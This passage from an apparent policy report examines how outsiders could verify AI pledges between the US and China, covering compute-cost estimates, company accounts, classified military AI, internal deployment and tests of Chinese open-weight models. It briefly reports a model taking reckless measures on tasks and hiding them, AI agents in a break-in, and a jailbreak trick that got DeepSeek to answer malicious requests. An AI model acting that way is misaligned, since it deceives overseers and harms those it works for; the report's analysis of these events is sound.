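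### From spending to training runs

Analysts can turn an amount of training into money, and compare the result with a company's accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&amp;D compute spending*, did this for Epoch AI with the following formula:

Cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour, where utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Dividing the FLOP by this figure gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the price gives the cost in dollars.

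The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same peak speed as the H100, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but slower connections between chips. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s at 25 per cent utilisation would need about 11.2 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of about 15 to 35 per cent for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3. Depending on the values chosen, the same run could cost anywhere from $12 million to $56 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to find the likely range of totals. They also estimated the training compute of models whose developers had not disclosed enough to calculate it.

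They then compared the cost of final training runs, which produced the released models, with each company's total spending on compute for research and development. Because developers pay for training before they release a model, the researchers matched each period of spending with models released about three months later.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Origin of the spending figure |
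|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% (about $480 million) | Epoch AI's estimate |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% (about $32 million) | Prospectus |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% (about $27 million) | Prospectus |

Epoch AI had to estimate OpenAI's research spending, but the two Chinese companies had disclosed their totals in documents for which they were legally responsible. At the time, Epoch AI also had to rely on the press for Anthropic's spending, using a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025.

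The percentages are less certain than the totals. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's $216 million covers only computing services bought from other companies, because the prospectus does not list the cost of Z.ai's own research hardware separately. Its true share is therefore probably somewhat lower than 12.3 per cent.

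The rest of the money went on experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. The cost of a secret training run would be part of this remainder. For OpenAI the remainder was about $4.5 billion, which would pay for roughly 20 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at $2 an hour and 25 per cent utilisation. The estimate contains no evidence that OpenAI made such runs, but they could not be ruled out from its total spending.

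### What a budget can rule out

Accounts are more useful for showing that a company could not have afforded a breach. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, would cost about $225 million on the same assumptions. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research computing in a year. Even at the lowest price and highest utilisation in Denain and Wu's ranges, the run would cost $120 million, or 85 per cent of that spending, leaving little to develop the models MiniMax did release. If its accounts are honest and complete, MiniMax almost certainly did not do a run that large.

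A lower limit would be much harder to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would forbid runs costing as little as $2.2 million. That is under 2 per cent of MiniMax's research computing bill, and about 0.02 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The largest companies, most of which are American, could most easily hide such a run in their accounts.

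The method also fails if a developer's accounts do not record its computing power. A prospectus shows grants, but it may not show that a government lets the developer use a state data centre free of charge. A parent company might also pay the bill, and smuggled chips may appear under a false description.

Securities law requires listed American companies to report some incidents quickly. Since December 2023, they have had four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding that it matters to investors, unless the attorney general allows a delay for national security or public safety. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private in July 2026, so the rule did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The rule now applies to Anthropic, but a dangerous accident that cost investors nothing could still go unreported.

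Company accounts contain almost no information about whether a developer tested a model properly or whether a weapon requires a human decision. They rarely even separate the cost of training from the cost of serving customers. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus described a system that moves work between different chips and cloud companies, so the same rental bill can cover either training or serving customers. The cloud companies may know more than shareholders, and Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers, which are also its competitors, might learn about its computing needs.

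Companies sometimes explain what their spending is for. SpaceX wrote that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Zhipu told investors that large language models would pass through five stages ending in consciousness, but said it could not guarantee reaching the last two. A foreign government can learn something about the companies' intentions from these passages. But the companies wrote them to attract investors, and auditors check the amount spent rather than its purpose.

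## What American openness does not show

Leaks, safety reports and company accounts mostly concern commercial AI. They reveal much less about work that the American government classifies or about models that companies use only in their own research. The claim that outsiders would notice an American breach is weakest in these two areas.

### Classified military AI

The Pentagon publishes a good deal about its spending on AI. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. These figures show a foreign analyst that the effort is large, but not what the classified programmes do. The intelligence agencies publish only two spending totals, which together came to about $106 billion for 2024, and neither shows how much was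 spent on AI.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is also public. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon could comply with it and still violate the broader versions of the pledge on human involvement that Bessent described in November 2026. Congress has ordered yearly reports on the weapons approvals until 2029, but they go to the defence committees.

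A few members of Congress know more. The armed services and intelligence committees question officials in closed session, and the defence secretary may limit briefings on the most sensitive military programmes to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Members who object can't say publicly what they object to. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. They learned two years later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave reporters documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk.

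People who work on a classified programme can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or, by a set procedure, to the intelligence committees. An inspector general might not treat a breach of a political understanding with China as wrongdoing, since it would break no statute and the president might have ordered it. Giving classified documents to a reporter is a crime. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for leaking drone-strike documents that a news site published in 2015.

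Such leaks do happen. But if the threat of prison cut each insider's yearly chance of exposing a breach from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent, the yearly chance of at least one of 500 insiders exposing it would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent.

The American government could also build the most capable models itself. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI its top recommendation (Washington Times, 2025). The original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and the public did not learn its purpose until August 1945. But the wartime press was censored, and Soviet spies knew about the project anyway. A modern version would need huge numbers of chips from companies that publish financial accounts, so outsiders might notice the purchases without learning what the government was training.

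### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the public learned some of the terms on which the American military uses AI because of a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the court opinion that describes the events. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording, and the company refused.

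Hegseth then barred the Pentagon's contractors from doing business with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. In March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) describes an August ruling that the government could not punish the company for criticising its views. In September, however, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

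A Chinese analyst could have seen signs in public reports that the American armed forces had come to depend on Claude. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions risked disabling military systems during operations, according to a court filing described by The Jerusalem Post, and the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for Claude's removal.

The litigation revealed much less about what the military had done with Claude on its classified networks. Such litigation was also unusual. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government moved against Anthropic, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had cleared Elon Musk's Grok for classified use, according to The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). Neither company sued, so no judge published an account of their terms.

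Even the full text of every contract would not show whether the United States was complying with the Shenzhen understanding. No American law forbids weapons that choose their own targets, and the understanding did not create such a law. The Pentagon could therefore use a model in a weapon that violated the understanding without breaching an "any lawful use" contract.

### Models that only their makers use

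On 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Within three days, Trump was attacking the company over the contract dispute, but Anthropic did not announce the model until 7 April, six weeks after giving it to staff.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. A delay of weeks or months before release is normal, because after the main training run a developer still has to refine the model, test it and find enough computing power to serve customers. Its own engineers can start using the model much sooner. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first.

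Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains why a company might prefer to keep such a system private. The company could use it to automate the work of skilled AI researchers, who are its scarcest resource, and then build the next system with the results while "sheltered from external oversight and competitors' eyes". But the company needs revenue to pay for its chips, and an unsold model earns none directly. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to delay a release than to cancel it, unless the model's contribution to research is worth more than its sales.

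Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published in April, disclosed that staff were using the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models. On rare occasions it had taken reckless measures to finish a task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour before letting staff use it, but a pledge to test models before *release* would not have required that review. Outsiders learned of the incidents only because the company chose to describe them. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover an internal model only if the company decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

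Anthropic then restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which could use it to find flaws in their own software. It released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after its staff began using the early version of Mythos. For much of that time, most outsiders could read about Mythos's abilities but not test them.

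OpenAI chose to publish more about its internal work in November 2026. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those involving writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

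Four days later, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

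A faster fall in loss could come from better methods, larger training runs or both, and the loss figures alone can't show which. Only larger runs could break a limit measured in FLOP. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's models and code.

If OpenAI had published neither post, foreign analysts could still have tracked its data centres, some of its spending and the models it sold. They might have guessed from new releases that progress was speeding up. But they would have had no good way to learn how much research the agents were doing, and state disclosure laws do not require a developer to publish that.

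People might have learned about Mythos even if Anthropic had not announced it. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, documents leaked through Fortune described a new tier of models "larger than Opus", the company's top line until then. Programmers would also have noticed a sudden rise in reports of old software flaws. If a company used such a model only for its own research and its files did not leak, outsiders would see neither clue.

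American officials sometimes learn about new AI models before the public does. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem step by step before answering, its staff briefed the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, The Washington Times reports. OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its rivals. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up. The officials had early notice of OpenAI's model, but neither they nor OpenAI had anticipated DeepSeek's.

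The government has since made early access more formal. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The order is public, but VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei calls the arrangement "like a secret regulatory regime". If Washington had promised Beijing to test dangerous models before release, much of the evidence that it was keeping that promise would be secret.

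### The cryptography findings

The NSA's secret work with the companies extended to encryption, the mathematics that keeps online data private. VandeHei reports that since the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break it. The administration asked them to pause.

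According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which cites two anonymous sources, all three companies paused their research. Anthropic's had been on hold since October, and Google brought its research almost to a stop in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and "exact discovery timelines", and did not mention a pause.

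Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. Withholding the later findings may well have been responsible, because a published method would help attackers before banks and websites could upgrade. But a government could use the same reasoning to hide a breach.

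The secret became public anyway, and fairly quickly, which people who consider America transparent can cite in reply. Other facts about the companies' work took much longer to become public.

| What the public did not know | When it began | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pause in cryptography research | November 2026 | About 7 December | 1 to 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's pause | October 2026 | 3 December | 5 to 9 weeks |
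| Staff use of Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Talks between the companies and the government on encryption | Summer 2026 | Early December | About 3 to 5 months |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | Early 2026 | 22 November | About 8 to 11 months |
| Discovery of the cryptographic weaknesses | Withheld | 2 to 5 December | Unknown |

The first three delays are shorter than a 100-day training run, but outsiders might not learn of a breach before such a run finished, because a breach could be easier to hide. Anonymous sources exposed the pauses when researchers at several companies were frustrated and the NSA was preparing a public warning, and Anthropic itself announced Mythos Preview. A small team breaking a pledge on the president's orders would not plan to announce it, and secrets of that kind have lasted longer, including the one about the CIA's toxin.

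The first reports were also hard to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. The NSA urged organisations to speed up their upgrades and, on the same day, joined other agencies in announcing that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged in price. A Chinese analyst reading the American press that week would have known that something had happened, but not how serious it was.

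The episode also bears on incident reporting. By the time Bessent proposed a system of AI alerts to his Chinese counterpart on 20 September, the administration had probably been discussing the encryption problem with the companies for weeks. Neither VandeHei nor Caputo and colleagues mention any notice to Beijing, and the administration had not promised to give any. But Chinese banks and websites use much of the same cryptography as American ones, so a useful definition of an incident might have to include discoveries that each government would most want to keep secret.

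Future findings of this kind may stay secret for longer. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at significant findings, according to Geo News. It is not clear whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. If they made the findings classified, researchers who now risk their jobs by complaining to a reporter would risk prison. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. They may be able to do the same mathematics, but that would not help a foreign government learn what American companies had already found.

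### The view from Beijing

Chinese state media have linked American AI to PRISM, a programme under which the NSA obtained users' data from American internet companies. China Daily's *From the PRISM scandal to AI weaponization* (2026) argues that this surveillance "is not history" and that the United States has added AI to its cyberwarfare tools. China Daily has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the public did not learn of PRISM, which began in 2007, until Snowden's documents revealed it in 2013. Reports that the NSA secretly vets AI models are likely to strengthen the suspicion that American companies work closely with American intelligence agencies.

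China's officials were quick to use what became public about military AI. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that "unrestricted application of AI by the military" could lead to a world like that of the *Terminator* films. The Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, by Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that large language models are still too unpredictable and insecure. Both men were responding to the Pentagon's demand for freedom to use AI as it liked, which the dispute had made public. That demand is much better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted permission to do than of what it was doing.

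Anthropic openly announced its restricted release of Mythos, but the release still worried Chinese analysts. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, calls the group with access an "exclusive AI club." Li objects to exclusion rather than concealment. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

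ChinaTalk found that few Chinese commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, although Amodei is known in China for supporting export controls. JPMorganChase reports that some in China called the model a "reverse DeepSeek", because DeepSeek had surprised Americans in much the same way a year earlier. American disclosures can evidently persuade a sceptical foreign audience. But Chinese security firms could not test the model themselves, and China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese companies would not be told about the flaws it found in software they also used.

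Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, expected this problem to grow. Chinese companies had been able to study the best American models because anyone could pay to use them. In an article that ChinaTalk translated, Founder Park wrote that if developers stopped selling their strongest models, trailing labs would struggle even to find out how those models worked, and AI companies would become more secretive to prevent leaks.

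## Chinese open-weight models and technical reports

Chinese AI companies often give away the kinds of models that American companies only sell access to. On 26 July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of its model Kimi K3, ten days after announcing it. Foreign analysts could then study the model without permission from Moonshot or the Chinese government.

An open-weight model's files describe its architecture and let anyone count its parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts, so only 104 billion parameters are active. Before Moonshot published the files, outside estimates of the active parameters were as low as 50 billion.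 Researchers soon used the files in their own work. The first version of *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architecture, appeared two days before Moonshot announced K3. A later version checked one of the paper's predictions against K3's configuration, and the prediction held.

Many developers also publish a technical report describing how they built a model and how it performed. *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six repositories of engineering code that Moonshot released alongside its 47-page report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the model's number of layers, its learning rate and two techniques that kept training stable, though DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why they work. Readers can check the architecture described in such a report against the model's files, but they cannot check most of the account of training.

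Outsiders can also test what a model refuses to do. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, found that several DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Running the weights on their own hardware lets outsiders distinguish censorship trained into a model from filters in the developer's app. Users can also undo some of the training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss topics censored in China.

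### Official tests

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of the larger version, V4 Pro, a week later. CAISI ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the set-up. It chose its nine benchmarks before seeing any results. Two were not public, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained on their answers.

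| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Built from public challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
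| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Seen by a few outsiders at most | 79% | 63% | 46% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. If θ is a model's ability and δ is the difficulty of a task, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted an ability score for each model to the results, using a scale on which an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three-quarters of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent of the time.

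V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had been the previous November, but CAISI put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own paper put the gap on reasoning tests at three to six months, and the scores DeepSeek chose to report, taken together, made V4 look level with American models only two months old. V4 nearly matched its rivals on well-known public exams but fell behind on tests that DeepSeek could not have trained it for. DeepSeek may have trained it on questions similar to the public ones, or may have reported only the benchmarks that favoured it. CAISI belongs to a rival government and nobody else can rerun PortBench, but anyone who doubts the result can download V4 and write another private test.

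The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI used 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and also ran longer simulated attacks, on which the gap was wider. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the newer result did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps in hacking ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

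In July, before Kimi K3's weights were released, the two institutes jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 never used one to take full control of the target, while the best American models did so with 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

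Those results soon went out of date. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more post-training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its general index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). On a hacking test, K3 scored 33 per cent and K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

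### Estimating training compute

The number of active parameters and the number of training tokens are enough for a rough estimate of training compute:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This estimate leaves out some computation, including attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. It also covers only the main training run.

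The food-delivery company Meituan disclosed both numbers for its open-weight model. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cunningham (2026) warns in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that using LongCat's total of 1.6 trillion parameters would make the answer 33 times too high.

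Moonshot did not disclose K3's token count, according to Cunningham, who uses LongCat's instead. With that count, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Cunningham reports 2.4 × 10²⁵. *Kimi K2* (2025) lists a count of 15.5 trillion tokens for an earlier Moonshot model. Using that count would cut the K3 estimate by more than half.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
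|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3, with K2's token count | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3, with LongCat's token count | 104 billion | 35 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

K3's missing token count matters most when the model is close to a compute limit. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. K3 would cross that threshold at 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than K2's count, so an inspector with only the weights could not tell whether K3 had exceeded it. Limits further away are easier to check. K3 would have stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, only if Moonshot had used fewer than 1.6 trillion tokens, about a tenth of what it used for K2. K3 would have needed 160 trillion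 tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nobody can count training tokens from the weights, so a disclosed number rests on the developer's word. A second disclosure makes a false number harder to hide. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gave 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the main run. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible 35 per cent of its standard peak speed. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of those hours, each chip would have had to run faster than its design allows.

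Small technical details can also identify hardware that a company prefers not to name. In its model card, Meituan says only that LongCat ran on "AI ASIC" chips (processors designed for AI). But Meituan also disclosed that the chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham notes that this rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 chips, which all have more memory, and points to the older 910B or something similar. Meituan did not publish the duration of the final run, but on that assumption Cunningham estimates that it took about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

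### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's disclosures about hardware became harder to interpret with V4. The company said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said its newest systems would support V4, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascend chips. But as Cunningham points out, training has several stages, and Huawei did not specify which used its chips. Pre-training is the expensive stage. Much of post-training consists of running the model, collecting its answers and scoring them, and Huawei's chips come much closer to matching Nvidia's at that work.

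*DeepSeek-V4* describes a method for dividing the model's work among chips. DeepSeek validated the method on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but released the Nvidia version of the code. The reported speed gains are for running the model, which includes generating answers for post-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes another team's post-training of V4 models on Ascend machines, so Huawei's chips can at least handle that stage. Neither these papers nor leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about the company's supply of Huawei chips establish where pre-training took place.

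If DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, China can produce a model of that quality without American hardware, and an agency that tracked only Nvidia chips would miss the run. If DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, American officials would want to know how it got them. Published weights don't show which chips a developer used or how long the run took. Cunningham estimates that a run the size of K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips and about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s.

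### Training on American models' answers

Technical reports are often vaguest about data. DeepSeek lists its training data as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". Researchers can sometimes extract text that a model memorised, but they can't recover a full list of its training data. This makes it hard for outsiders to confirm or refute the charge of distillation that American agencies made against six Chinese firms in September 2026. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic had already accused MiniMax of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it alleged for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

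Distillation is an ordinary technique, and DeepSeek openly describes using it. It trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained V4 to imitate them all. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune (2026). American companies object to Chinese firms secretly copying closed models whose terms of use forbid it.

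Weights contain only faint evidence of this. The testing firm Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because a model could learn to do so from AI-written text on the web.

People disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at hacking. This would make sense if American models had refused to write the attacks K3 needed to copy, although Moonshot then raised its score sharply within three months. Just after K3 topped a coding leaderboard on the ranking site Arena, ahead of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the site, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by copying. The ranking is some evidence for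 his view, but a model can beat its teacher at one kind of task and still have learned a great deal from it.

Distillation also weakens limits on training compute. The formula counts the operations used to train the student but not those used to train the teacher, so a developer could stay under a limit and still acquire abilities that took far more compute to create. If the developer left the teacher out of its technical report, its methods would look more efficient than they were.

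### Models that companies keep back

A released model shows only the minimum that a Chinese developer can do. Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on the hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Outsiders know about the stronger version only because Moonshot described it. CAISI likewise compared released models when it estimated an eight-month gap, so the gap between the best private models could be larger or smaller.

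The weights also contain no record of experiments or abandoned models. Cunningham suggests that a final run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model, in line with what Denain and Wu found in most of the company accounts they studied. At that ratio, if K3's final run took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its whole development would have used at least 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Open-weight releases are most useful for checking promises about safety. If China had promised that its companies would release only models that refuse to help with cyberattacks, the July tests of K3 would have exposed a breach within a week of its launch, but they would not have shown whether Moonshot tested K3 before releasing it. A release could also reveal that a training run had far exceeded a limit, but only after the run had finished, and a company that knew it had broken the limit could keep the model private.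 Weights are almost no help in checking whether companies report incidents. They are also almost no help in checking military pledges, since any army can download a model and adapt it.

### Whether the window is closing

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing its weights, and claimed that it rivalled the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private while releasing those of smaller models, and ByteDance has done the same with its main Doubao models. Moonshot AI, by contrast, published the full weights of its best model in *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* less than two weeks before the Qwen4-Max launch.

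The written disclosures are shrinking faster than the supply of weights. Moonshot gave a token count for K2 but not for K3, and it launched K3.1 Pro with a blog post instead of a technical report (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the post-training compute as "substantially larger" than K3's. The standard formula for estimating training compute can't capture that increase, because the two models have the same size and the same main training run. As more of the compute moves into post-training, estimates based on the main run will miss more of the total.

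Chinese companies also have more reason to charge for their models as they improve. Fortune reports that Moonshot priced K3 at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Moonshot published K3's weights under a more restrictive licence than the one for its code, though such a licence does little to stop a foreign agency from testing a model.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, foreigners could still test the models through the companies' own services, as AISI and CAISI did with K3. But the two institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. A company can also read the testers' questions, block their accounts or change the model between tests. Outsiders would also no longer know how many parameters were active, so their estimates of training compute would depend on two guesses instead of one.

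## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings

Before a Chinese company offers a chatbot to the public in China, it normally has to give documents and test accounts to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The government can therefore test a model even if the company keeps the weights private and shuts out foreign testers. The CAC publishes only a little of what it receives. It runs two systems, an algorithm registry and a newer filing procedure for generative AI, and many companies go through both.

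### The algorithm registry

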